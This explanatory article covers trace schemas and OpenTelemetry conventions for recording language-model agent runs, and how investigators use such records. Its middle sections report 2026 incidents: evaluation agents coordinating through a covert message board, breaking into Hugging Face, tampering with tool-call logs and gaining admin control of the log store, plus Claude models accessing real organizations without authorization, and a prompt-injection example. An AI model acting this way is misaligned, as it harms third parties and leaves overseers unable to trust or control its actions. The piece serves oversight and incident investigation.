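# Trace and Telemetry Schemas for Language Model Agents

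## What an agent trace is and who reads it

An agent trace is a structured record of what a language model agent did during one run. It includes the calls to the model, the tools used, the start and end of each step, and sometimes the text exchanged along the way. A language model takes text as input and generates more text. An agent runs a language model in a loop: the model chooses an action, a surrounding program carries it out, and the model receives the result before choosing again. Agents now edit code, answer support requests and query company databases. One task can take hundreds of steps, so the final answer shows little of how the agent reached it.

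Engineers first built tracing for web services, where a single customer request may pass through a dozen programs and someone has to find the slow or broken one. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats and code for traces, has extended both to cover language models. Much of the vocabulary of agent tracing comes from this project.

### The agent loop

The program around the model is the harness. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Its loop has four steps:

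1. The harness assembles the input. For Codex this means general instructions, a list of the available tools with their arguments, a description of the agent's permissions, the current working directory, and last of all the user's message.
2. The harness sends the input to the model. The model replies either with a message for the user or with a tool call, which is a piece of structured text holding the tool's name, its arguments and an identifier. In Bolin's example the model requests the shell tool with the command `cat README.md`, which prints a file.
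3. The harness executes the call. The model cannot run anything itself.
4. The harness adds the request and its result to the input, both under the same identifier, and calls the model again.

The loop stops when the model replies with a message instead of a tool call. That message may be the least important product of the run because, as Bolin points out, a coding agent's main output is often the code it changed.

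The model keeps nothing from one call to the next. Willison explains in *How coding agents work* that the software has to replay the entire conversation every time. In Codex, each new input begins with an exact copy of the previous one. The input to a late model call therefore contains nearly everything that happened before it, unless the conversation has grown too long and the harness has replaced the older parts with a summary.

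All this traffic passes through the harness, which makes it the natural place to record a run, but a record made there is incomplete. OpenAI's server, not Codex, orders the opening parts of the prompt and controls the text of the system message. Codex receives the model's reasoning only as a short summary and an encrypted block. When a tool runs on another machine, the harness can record only the result that the tool returns.

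### One run as a span tree

OpenTelemetry's *LLM call examples* includes a run short enough to draw in full. A user asks about the weather in Paris. The model requests the `get_weather` tool with Paris as the location. The application runs the tool, which returns "rainy, 57°F", and a second model call turns the result into a sentence for the user. The drawing below adds an enclosing span for the agent, as in OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call*. The times are invented because the original has none.

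```
span                          time        0 s                        6 s
invoke_agent                  0.0–6.0 s   [============================]
├─ chat gpt-4                 0.2–1.4 s    [====]
├─ execute_tool get_weather   1.6–4.4 s           [============]
└─ chat gpt-4                 4.6–5.8 s                          [====]
```

Each line is a **span**, the record of one timed operation. A span has a name, a start time, an end time and its own identifier. It usually also has the identifier of a parent span, which records the larger operation that includes this one. The top span has no parent, so OpenTelemetry's *Traces* calls it the root. All four spans share a trace identifier, and together they make up the **trace**.

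The shape of the tree depends on the application's code. If no code opens the enclosing `invoke_agent` span, the other three spans have no common parent and may end up as three separate traces that a reader has to piece together by time. Real trees are also much bigger. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026), a study of fault detection in agent runs, reports tens to a few hundred spans for a typical run, and 64 for a representative run of one database agent. Besides model and tool calls, its traces have spans for memory operations, handoffs between agents and the decisions of guardrails (checks that can block an action).

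An **attribute** is a named value on a span. The first model span's attributes include the number of input tokens (47), the number of output tokens (17) and the reason the model stopped (a tool call). A token is a word or part of a word. The second model span has 97 input tokens and 52 output tokens.

An **event** marks a moment and has no duration. If the harness checked its permission rules at 1.5 seconds and allowed the weather call, it could record that decision as an event. Programmers used to attach events directly to spans. In March 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Deprecating Span Events API* announced that the project would phase out this method for new code, and that new code should instead write each event as a named log record linked to the current span. Existing span events stay valid, so people who work with traces will probably see both forms over the next few years.

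**Instrumentation** is the code that creates spans and events while the agent runs. It may come built into the harness, or a developer may add it. A component called an exporter then sends the data to a **backend**, the system that stores traces and lets people search and display them.

### Metrics, traces and transcripts

*Agent System Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that most tools for observing agents collect metrics, logs and traces, the usual three types of data in software monitoring. A different division of the data is more useful for agents because the text of the run matters so much.

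| Record | What it holds | What the Paris run contributes |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics | Totals and distributions over many operations | 144 input tokens, 69 output tokens, the durations of two model calls |
| Trace | Single operations with their times, order and attributes | The four spans in the drawing |
| Transcript | The full text of the run | The question, the tool call with its argument, the tool's result and the answer |

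Metrics take little storage and are quick to query, but they omit nearly everything about the individual run. They can also mislead a reader who forgets how the loop works. For example, the 144 input tokens count the user's question twice, because the second model call received the whole conversation again. In a run of a hundred calls, the total input token count can be many times the length of the conversation.

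A trace preserves the order and timing that metrics lose, but whether it includes the text of prompts and tool calls depends on a setting. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the data excludes prompt content and tool arguments by default because they can be sensitive. The default trace of the Paris run therefore contains neither the word "Paris" nor the weather. A reader can see that the model requested a tool, that `get_weather` ran for 2.8 seconds, and that the model then produced 52 tokens, but can't see the text it produced.

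If content capture is on, the instrumentation can store the messages as attributes on the model spans, and the trace then contains a transcript. In the Paris run, the last model span contains the whole transcript, with the question, tool call and result in its input and the answer in its output.

The word "trace" has more than one meaning. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a transcript as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results, and gives "trace" and "trajectory" as other names for it. hamel.dev's *What is a trace?* (2025) uses "trace" the same way, but warns that vendors define both "trace" and "span" differently. A trace in OpenTelemetry's sense can include every span and still contain none of the conversation. Anyone promised "full traces" of an agent should therefore ask which meaning the supplier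 intends.

### Engineers and investigators

Engineers who operate an agent mostly care about many runs at once. They want to know what a task costs, how long users wait, how often calls fail, and whether any of these got worse after the last release. They use metrics to answer these questions and traces to explain unusual runs. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* opens with an agent that took 45 seconds to answer a simple question. The cause might be the model, a slow tool or a series of retries, and an engineer can quickly see which from a span tree. In the drawing above, the tool took 2.8 of the 6 seconds, more than both model calls together. Engineers don't need the text of the conversation for any of this, and they can discard most runs and still estimate the averages well.

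An investigator starts from one run, or a handful of them, and wants the full record. Someone lost money, a file disappeared, or a customer got wrong advice, and the investigator needs to find out what the agent saw, what it did and why. A chart of average delays is of little use for this. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the investigators of a July 2026 incident, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, worked from over a thousand unredacted transcripts.

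The investigator's job is hard because the run in question often looks healthy. In the Paris example, the tool definition describes the location as a city and state, but the model supplied only "Paris". Suppose the weather service took this to mean Paris, Texas, while the user was packing for France. Every operation would keep OpenTelemetry's default status, `Unset`, which means that it completed without an error. The token counts would be ordinary and the error rate would be zero. With content capture on, an investigator would find the bare "Paris" and could become suspicious, but they would need the service's own log to learn which city it looked up.

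(The same tool definition requires a temperature unit, which the call omits, and it names the tool `get_current_weather` instead of `get_weather`. These are presumably slips in the documentation. Still, only somebody with the text could catch them.)

*Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) points out that HTTP 200, the code a web server returns to report success, is no evidence that the answer was correct. The paper adds that a fault can occur long before the failure it causes, as when an out-of-date memory record at step 3 leads to a failure at step 18. An engineer who opens the span for step 18 will see no reason for the error, because its cause is fifteen steps earlier, in a memory lookup that succeeded.

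A transcript can't by itself establish that an agent completed its task, because the agent's closing message is only a claim. In Anthropic's example, an agent ends by telling the user that the flight is booked, but the outcome that counts is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agent records, notes that even a correct answer doesn't show which evidence supported it or whether the tool calls were justified.

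*Towards an Agent Operating System* concludes that the unit of observation for agents is undefined because a single model call is too small, a full trajectory takes too many resources, and a distribution over many trajectories needs more runs than production provides. That seems too pessimistic, since the difficulty arises mainly if one record has to serve everybody. Engineers can do most of their work with metrics and light traces, while investigators need the full trajectory despite the resources it takes. The main problem is that nobody knows in advance which run an investigator will want, and no one can add the missing text afterwards.

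The same person can also fill both roles. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system whose traces let its developers attribute delay to individual agents, which is operational work. The developers can also investigate a wrong answer by following it back to the model call, tool call or choice of agent where it originated.

### Schemas and shared field names

Five of that system's agents each write their own log, so following one request means joining the logs of all the agents it reached. Someone investigating the Paris run would likewise have to join the harness's trace with the weather service's log. The format of the records matters because joining them is slow and error-prone unless the programs use the same names for the same things.

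A schema is a fixed description of the fields in a record, giving each field's name, type, meaning and allowed values. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions* are schemas of this kind that give operations and data common names across codebases, libraries and platforms. Without them, even a simple item goes by several names. A model call is a `chat` span in OpenTelemetry's examples, an `LLM_CALL` in the recordings behind *When Agentic Executions Fail*, which used the tracing product Langfuse, and an `llm_call` in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026). A person can see that these names are equivalent, but a search for one misses the others without warning, and the resulting count of model calls still looks plausible.

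Fields with the same name but different meanings cause more trouble. In the Paris run, the application requested `gpt-4`, and a particular version, `gpt-4-0613`, answered. If two programs each have a field called `model`, and one stores the requested name while the other stores the version that answered, anyone comparing them will find a mismatch where there is none. OpenTelemetry avoids this by storing the two values in separate fields.

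Some fields exist mainly to let readers join records. The schema in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* gives every full task run a session identifier, and every step an agent identifier and a position in that agent's sequence. A tool call's identifier similarly links the records of a single call. When content capture is on, the identifier appears in the model's request, on the tool span and in the next input, so a reader can match the request to its execution and result. When content capture is off, the first model span in OpenTelemetry's example no longer includes it. A reader can still match the records if there is only one tool call, but if a model requests five at once, the reader has to infer from timing which execution belongs to which request.

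*AgentTrace* (2026), a logging framework for agents, writes its schema as a mapping, $L(S:E:C) \rightarrow R$. $S$ is the kind of activity (the agent's reasoning, its operations, or its dealings with outside systems and data), $E$ is the content of the event, $C$ is the surrounding metadata, and $R$ is the resulting record. The framework requires $R$ to follow the schema, preserve the chronological order of events, be faithful to what the agent did, and be analyzable by other tools. Software can automatically check that a record follows the schema, but a record that passes this check can still be false.

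No single schema has become standard yet, and Wang and colleagues list a unified schema among the field's open problems. The main candidate, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems*, still had the status "Development" in April 2026. It specified that existing instrumentation should keep emitting the older names by default, so two programs that both follow OpenTelemetry can use different names for the same field.

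## Deciding what the record must answer

A schema defines the names of fields, but someone must first choose which fields to record, and nobody can add a missing one after the run ends. So it makes sense to start with the questions people ask after an agent has caused harm. Some of these questions come from thinking about how agents fail. Others became pressing in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic had to work out how their own agents had broken into other organizations' systems.

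### Causes of agent incidents

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the immediate error to the working conditions and management decisions behind it. The paper defines an incident as an event involving the use of an AI agent that directly or indirectly causes harm, and sorts possible causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors.

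System factors stay the same from one use of the agent to the next. They include the training data and feedback, the learning method, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and the harness, which Ezell and colleagues call scaffolding. A fault in one of these factors can cause a whole class of incidents, and even the developer may struggle to find it. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI could only suggest that several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone might have combined to cause it.

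Contextual factors are specific to the occasion: how the user worded the task, which tools were available, and what information the agent could reach. For example, suppose a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history before giving advice. If the order service limits how often the agent can query it, some customers will get generic advice instead, even though the agent itself has not changed.

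Cognitive errors are faults in what the agent did with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into four types, which they illustrate with an agent that adds payments to a website. The agent might overlook existing code (observation), misunderstand subscriptions and leave out recurring billing (understanding), build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available (decision-making), or choose well but forget to handle errors (execution). These labels describe behavior and don't assume that the agent has a human-like mind.

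One incident can have causes of all three kinds. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions, obeys them, and sends a user's data to a stranger, an attack called prompt injection. The page contained malicious instructions, the harness passed them to the model unfiltered, and the model followed them instead of the user's. Each cause has its own remedy, often one that a different party must apply, so an investigator who stops at the first plausible cause will probably leave the others in place.

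To test these explanations, an investigator needs three categories of information. Ezell and colleagues distinguish what belongs in an incident report from what developers and deployers should keep in case an investigator asks for it.

| Information | Causes it mainly tests | In the incident report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | All three kinds | A redacted log, or the parts that are not sensitive | Complete inputs and outputs of the model and the harness, with times and identifiers for the user, session and component |
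| System documentation and access | System factors | The exact model and system version, links to public documentation, non-sensitive settings | Training details and change logs; in severe cases, access to the harness code and the model itself |
| Tool information | Contextual factors | Each tool's name, version, functions and access requirements | What the agent attempted, what the tool returned, how the agent got access, and the tool's state before, during and after |

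Privacy is the main reason for the split. A complete log may contain somebody's medical questions or bank details, and many people may read an incident report. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies store complete logs for a default period and extend it if an investigation begins. They would also allow longer storage from the start for agents that handle purchases or financial decisions. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected a policy violation. Some approved customers of OpenAI and Anthropic have agreements under which the supplier normally stores nothing, so it may have little to investigate after an incident.

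The mapping from information to causes is too strict in places. Ezell and colleagues mark the user's prompt as evidence about contextual factors and not about cognitive errors, but an investigator can't tell whether an agent misunderstood a request without reading the request. Investigators have to compare the model's output with everything the model received, so it is risky to drop some kinds of logs because only one kind of cause seems likely.

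Their own case study is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email make the office assistant reveal confidential data. The public advisories explain what happened but not why the model complied. It may have mistaken the hidden instructions for a legitimate request, or it may have recognized them as malicious and obeyed anyway. These faults need different fixes. To tell which one occurred, an investigator would need the email as the model received it, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. Even the reasoning might mislead, because it doesn't always match the process that produced the model's action.

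Most of the practical obstacles that Ezell and colleagues list concern access to records: short retention, privacy law, and companies' weak incentive to share what they find. The incidents of 2026 added other obstacles that their framework barely covers. Companies had records that nobody had read closely, or that did not distinguish one agent from another. In one case, the agents had tampered with the record.

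### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models with ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified weakness in a program. The agents ran in isolated environments and could install software through Artifactory, an internal package store. They used Artifactory to leave messages for one another and to reach the internet, and between July 11 and July 13 they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI published a technical report on August 26, and Wijk and colleagues published an independent investigation the same day. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, carried out that investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research.

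OpenAI had several chances to notice. Its report gives these dates:

| Date | What people or monitoring tools picked up | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response reported |
| June 27 | A security alert led responders to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
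| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of Artifactory | Took it offline, preserved its storage and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity by accounts associated with Artifactory | Began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| July 20 | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside storage account that the agents had used | Contacted Hugging Face and established the connection |

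Hugging Face announced a break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its own data was safe. The two companies made the connection on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, when they compared identifiers. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found. Its investigators had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same outside storage account. No single trace showed the connection, so finding it depended on both companies having recorded exact credentials, server names and account names.

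Better logging would not have helped much with the earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes them as signs that OpenAI missed and failed to act on, and OpenAI concedes in hindsight that some could have triggered an earlier response. The June responders had already identified the message board, but according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp its significance at the time of the July repairs. OpenAI also estimates in retrospect that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Wijk and colleagues did not set out to check OpenAI's claims.

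One weakness was in the records, because OpenAI had given many of its research workloads the same Artifactory credential. If a server identifies its callers by credential alone, its log can show that some agent made a request but not which one. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads in early July.

### What the independent investigators could establish

Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from a copy of the main message board, whose 1.2 million entries they resolved into more than 70,000 messages and files, and from about 1,300 transcripts that included the models' raw reasoning. They could request more data but had no direct access to OpenAI's infrastructure. Ezell and colleagues recommend giving investigators access to the same model version after severe incidents so that they can re-create what happened. Wijk and colleagues could not run the internal research model behind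 most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it.

The investigators' account depended heavily on which transcripts they had. OpenAI first supplied about 285 that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion. Such a search tends to miss agents that passed on information but never attacked anything. On the investigators' third visit, OpenAI added an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts that mentioned the main message board, and the investigators substantially revised their account.

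To measure what was still missing, the investigators drew 100 random messages from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity in the relevant week. But most of the transcripts had small gaps. Resets of an agent's working environment had wiped recent activity from the record, and some transcripts ended early. Allowing for these gaps, the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the activity itself. Agents had also communicated in other places that this copy of the board did not cover.

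The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. OpenAI told the investigators that it could not reconstruct the missing times within the available time and computing budget. The investigators estimated them instead and checked their estimates against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. Much of the published chronology therefore depends on estimated times, which ordinary spans would have made unnecessary.

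Tampering was a more serious problem. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set, contained tool calls whose record did not match what had run. The cases the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. But more skillful tampering would be harder to spot, and the investigators could not rule out that they had missed some cases.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile. OpenAI may be describing different runs. Or the logs may have accurately recorded what the harness received from the tool, but what it received was false. Protecting the stored log would not prevent this error, so an investigator would need a second record, made somewhere the agent could not reach.

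Despite these gaps, the records show that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model, and nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents' instructions limited them to the specified weakness, and their written reasoning shows that they recognized the attack as out of scope.

The agents' motive is less certain. OpenAI describes agents that wanted to cheat by finding the solutions. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked. Their account fits the record better, because within hours of setting up the board the agents had found a way to derive the expected answers, and they carried on anyway. The agents believed a scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in an unintended way, though OpenAI ran no such check. A reader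 with only the list of actions would see a break-in at a site that might hold answers and reasonably conclude that the agents wanted the answers.

The framework of Ezell and colleagues fits this case well. The agents' false belief about the scorer was a cognitive error. The tasks were a contextual factor. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model despite many attempts, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board came from those 198. Training was a system factor. OpenAI reviewed earlier training runs and found that models had received rewards after probing their environment in unintended ways, and that such probing became more common during one of the runs behind the main model. Traces of the July runs could not have contained that last finding, which came from training records.

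The investigators don't know why many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on July 12. They think it unlikely that agents edited the message board before OpenAI copied it on July 20, but they can't rule it out, because by July 19 agents had gained administrator rights over the system that stored it.

A complete record can still be too large for people to read. Many of these transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators left much of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. The agents made mistakes that took time to catch, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

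### Anthropic's search of its old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which covered 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. Anthropic began the review on July 23 and stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day. By the next day it had identified three incidents, across six runs, in which a model had gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems.

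The search was quick, but the earliest incidents dated from April, so they had gone unnoticed for at least twelve weeks. The two organizations Anthropic had reached had not detected anything either. Without OpenAI's announcement, the transcripts might have gone unreviewed for much longer.

Fortunately, Anthropic still had the transcripts. If it had deleted its evaluation transcripts after 30 days, the evidence from April would have been gone by the end of May. If it had stored only a random 1% of runs, the chance of keeping even one of the six would have been about 6%.

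Anthropic uses the models' written reasoning in the transcripts to explain what each model took its environment to be. The prompt said the environment was a simulation without internet access, but it was connected because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied it. An investigator needs both the prompt and a network log, because the prompt alone suggests that no outside system was reachable, and the log shows traffic to real companies but not what the model had been told about its environment.

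The three models reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that it had reached a real company and carried on. In two of its four runs, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and decided it was not, partly because it took the system date of 2026 as proof of a staged environment. An internal research model worked out that its target had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. The first two models would look much the same from their tool calls alone.

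Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. But it does not describe how it searched the 141,006 runs or how often that search would miss an incident, so outsiders can't judge whether there were only three incidents. It also does not say whether it checked the transcripts against network logs.

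It is unclear whether the newest model behaves better, and Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison. Anthropic also thinks that a prompt with clear limits would probably have kept the models off the internet. This is plausible, and would be easy to test by changing only the prompt and running the model again, if someone has kept the model, the environment and the original prompt. Anthropic regards the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it was discussing an independent review with METR that would include access to all the transcripts.

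Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a related incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The institute reported on August 4 that Mythos 5 had taken a series of unauthorized actions on the live internet during the institute's cybersecurity tests. In Anthropic's runs, any connection to the outside was a sign that something had gone wrong, but the institute's testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A reader would therefore have to compare each action with the permissions in force to find the ones that broke the rules.

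### Ten questions

METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have the most serious ones investigated in depth. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the central questions would be what "motives" drove the misbehavior and how training and deployment produced them. Every such investigation starts from the record of the run, though investigators can't fully answer these questions from the record alone.

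Wijk and colleagues agreed on seven questions with OpenAI before they began. The questions covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of actions, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and the influence of the benchmark. The list below breaks these into items a record can contain and adds targets, approvals and effects. The list applies to any action that matters, whether or not the action led to harm.

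1. What was asked? The record needs the task in its original wording, along with anything known about whether the task was possible. The ExploitGym results would look quite different to someone who didn't know that many of the tasks had no intended solution.

2. Which model ran? A product name is not enough. The GPT-5.6 Sol agents in the Hugging Face attack ran with fewer safeguards than the version OpenAI sells, so an investigator who tested the public version could easily reach the wrong conclusion.

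3. Which instructions applied? These include the system prompt, the user's request and the limits on what the agent was allowed to do. The record should also show what the environment really permitted, since in Anthropic's case the prompt was wrong about this. Other agents can be a further source of instructions. Those on OpenAI's message board received assignments from one another and may have treated them as orders.

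4. What had the agent seen? An investigator needs everything in the model's input before the action, including tool results, retrieved documents and messages from other agents. Otherwise there is no way to separate an agent that somebody misled from one that ignored good information.

5. What exactly did the agent do? "Used the shell tool" is of little use without the complete command, its time and its result. After the tampering at OpenAI, it is also worth having confirmation from the system that executed the command.

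6. What did it act on, and with whose credentials? The server, account or file should have an exact name, and each agent should have credentials of its own. The record should identify a credential without storing the secret itself, so that two organizations can still discover that they are investigating the same event.

7. Who approved it? During the attack, one agent submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face code repository with a harmless-sounding description. When Wijk and colleagues had an AI agent review the episode, it partly excused the behavior because other agents on the message board had approved the change. They had no authority to do so. An approval record should therefore name the approver and the source of their authority, and it should show exactly what they approved.

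8. What changed? The agent's own account is poor evidence. A software package that Mythos 5 published ran on 15 real systems, and the model took the activity for part of the exercise. Only the affected systems can show reliably what was different afterwards.

9. Which agent decided? The agent that carries out an action may have received it as an assignment. Of 30 transcripts that Wijk and colleagues sampled at random, nine belonged to agents whose assignments went back, directly or through others, to a single coordinating agent. The record should preserve that chain, including any messages that traveled outside the normal channels.

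10. Is anything missing or altered? An empty stretch in a log can mean that nothing happened, that a reset wiped the activity, that the retention period ran out, or that somebody removed it. A record should note its own known gaps. Investigators can look for the unknown ones as Wijk and colleagues did, by taking random entries from one record and trying to find them in another.

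## Recording model and tool calls with the OpenTelemetry conventions

A program that follows OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI (GenAI) automatically records the answers to some of these ten questions. It can record others if somebody changes a setting. The conventions have no field for a few of the answers, such as who approved an action.

The conventions define a type of span for each kind of operation, such as a model call, a document search or a tool execution. Each type has a rule for naming the span and a list of attributes, most of which begin with `gen_ai.`. The attribute `gen_ai.operation.name` identifies the operation. Each attribute has a requirement level, which determines when instrumentation should set it and how much a reader can rely on it being present.

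### Requirement levels

OpenTelemetry uses four levels:

- Required: the instrumentation must always set the attribute.
- Conditionally required: it must set the attribute whenever a stated condition holds. For example, `error.type` has to be there if the operation ended in an error.
- Recommended: it should set the attribute by default if the value is easy to obtain.
- Opt-in: it should set the attribute only if somebody has configured it to.

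An attribute's requirement level affects what a reader can infer when the attribute is missing. If a model span has no `error.type`, the call probably succeeded. If it has no temperature (a setting that controls how varied the model's output is), the application may not have set one, or the instrumentation may not have recorded it. If it has no messages, most likely nobody turned on message recording.

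Such inferences depend on well-written instrumentation, because OpenTelemetry doesn't reject a span that lacks its required attributes. Some requirements are also little stronger than recommendations in practice, because instrumentation only has to record the requested model "if available" and the conversation's identifier "when available".

### Model calls

OpenTelemetry's term for a model call is inference. These are the main attributes of an inference span in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*:

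| Attribute | Level | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | The kind of operation |
| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Required | The service, as far as the instrumentation can tell |
| `error.type` | Conditionally required | A class of error, such as `timeout` |
| `gen_ai.request.model` | Conditionally required | The model that the application requested |
| `gen_ai.conversation.id` | Conditionally required | The conversation or session |
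| `gen_ai.request.seed` | Conditionally required | A number that makes a repeated request more likely to give the same result |
| `gen_ai.response.model` | Recommended | The model that answered |
| `gen_ai.response.id` | Recommended | The identifier of the response |
| `gen_ai.response.finish_reasons` | Recommended | Why the model stopped |
| `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens` | Recommended | Token counts |
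| `gen_ai.request.temperature`, `gen_ai.request.max_tokens` and similar | Recommended | Settings of the request |
| `server.address` | Recommended | The server that received the request |
| `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in | The system prompt, if the application sends it separately |
| `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in | The conversation sent to the model |
| `gen_ai.output.messages` | Opt-in | The model's reply, including any tool calls |
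| `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in | The tools available to the model |

Only the operation and provider names are always required, so a span could satisfy the conventions while recording little more than a `chat` call to `openai` that lasted three seconds.

Even the provider name can be wrong. Gemini, Azure OpenAI and various hosting companies accept requests in OpenAI's format, so a developer can use OpenAI's client library to call another provider's model, and the instrumentation may still record `openai`. According to OpenTelemetry, the server address and the two model names may help identify the real system, but its conventions don't unconditionally require any of the three.

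The operation name of an inference span can be `chat`, `generate_content` (for interfaces like Gemini's) or `text_completion` (for an older style of interface), so counting only `chat` spans can miss some model calls.

The recommended attributes are useful to an investigator. A finish reason of `length` shows that the model reached its token limit, which could explain a half-written file. The response identifier is probably the easiest way for the provider to find the same call in its own logs. Token counts are easy to add up wrongly. The input count should already include tokens that the provider served from a cache of earlier input, so adding the separate cache counts to it counts those tokens twice.

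The conversation identifier is often missing from the records of agents that companies build themselves. Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, instrumentation should set it when a framework manages the conversation history or the provider stores the conversation on its own servers. Many harnesses instead assemble and replay the history in their own code, and OpenTelemetry leaves it to their developers to add the identifier. But Honeycomb, a tracing product, requires the identifier and the agent's name on every span that belongs to a conversation, so a trace can follow the conventions and still lack fields that the backend needs.

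When content capture is on, the input and output attributes each hold a list of messages. Every message has a role, such as user or tool, and one or more parts, which can be text, a tool call or a tool's response. A tool call and its response should have the same identifier, but in OpenTelemetry's example the response's identifier starts with a stray space, so an exact-match search would fail.

The `gen_ai.system_instructions` attribute is for instructions that the application sends separately from the conversation. Instructions sent as part of the conversation belong in `gen_ai.input.messages`, so an investigator who finds `gen_ai.system_instructions` empty has to check the messages before concluding that the model had no system prompt.

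### Why content is off by default

Under the OpenTelemetry conventions, instrumentation should not capture instructions, inputs or outputs by default, but should let users opt in. The stated reasons are that the text is sensitive and that there is often a lot of it. Recording it can raise storage costs and make the data subject to privacy regulations. It can also expose user data to people who shouldn't see it, because a company may want many engineers to see how long calls take but only a few to read what customers wrote.

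The repeated input makes the size problem worse for long agent runs. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens. After 100 model calls the conversation is 100,000 tokens long, but the 100 recorded inputs together hold

$$1{,}000 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 100) = 5{,}050{,}000$$

tokens, about 50 times as much. A single late input may also exceed the limit that a backend sets on the size of an attribute.

The only reason OpenTelemetry gives for leaving out tool definitions, however, is their size, and they rarely contain anything about a user. They tend to stay the same from call to call, so an operator could use very little storage by keeping one copy for each version of the agent.

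The default used to be more permissive. OpenTelemetry's early *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* allowed instrumentation to capture prompts and replies as long as users could turn this off, and listed privacy as the first reason for that option. It is worth checking what any old instrumentation still in use stores, because it may have been recording people's conversations without anyone having enabled this.

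The current default makes sense for library authors, who can't know where an operator will send the data or which laws apply there. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text separately and keeping a reference to it in the span. But operators who keep the default may not realize that the trace won't show what the user asked, which instructions applied, what the agent had seen or exactly what it did.

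### Document searches

Many agents search a collection of documents and add the results to the model's input. OpenTelemetry has a `retrieval` span for this.

| Attribute | Level | What it holds |
|---|---|---|
| `gen_ai.operation.name` | Required | `retrieval` |
| `error.type` | Conditionally required | A class of error |
| `gen_ai.data_source.id` | Conditionally required | The collection or database searched |
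| `gen_ai.provider.name` | Conditionally required | The service that ran the search |
| `server.address` | Recommended | The server that received the request |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text` | Opt-in | The search query |
| `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | Opt-in | The documents found |

By default, a retrieval span records where the agent searched, but not what it searched for or what it found. Opt-in attributes can add the query and results, but each document entry needs only an identifier and a relevance score. If a support agent quotes an old refund policy, for example, the span may show that the search returned `doc_123` with a score of 0.95. If somebody has edited `doc_123` since then, an investigator can't tell from the span what it said at the time. The original wording should be in the input of the next model call, if the operator captured it.

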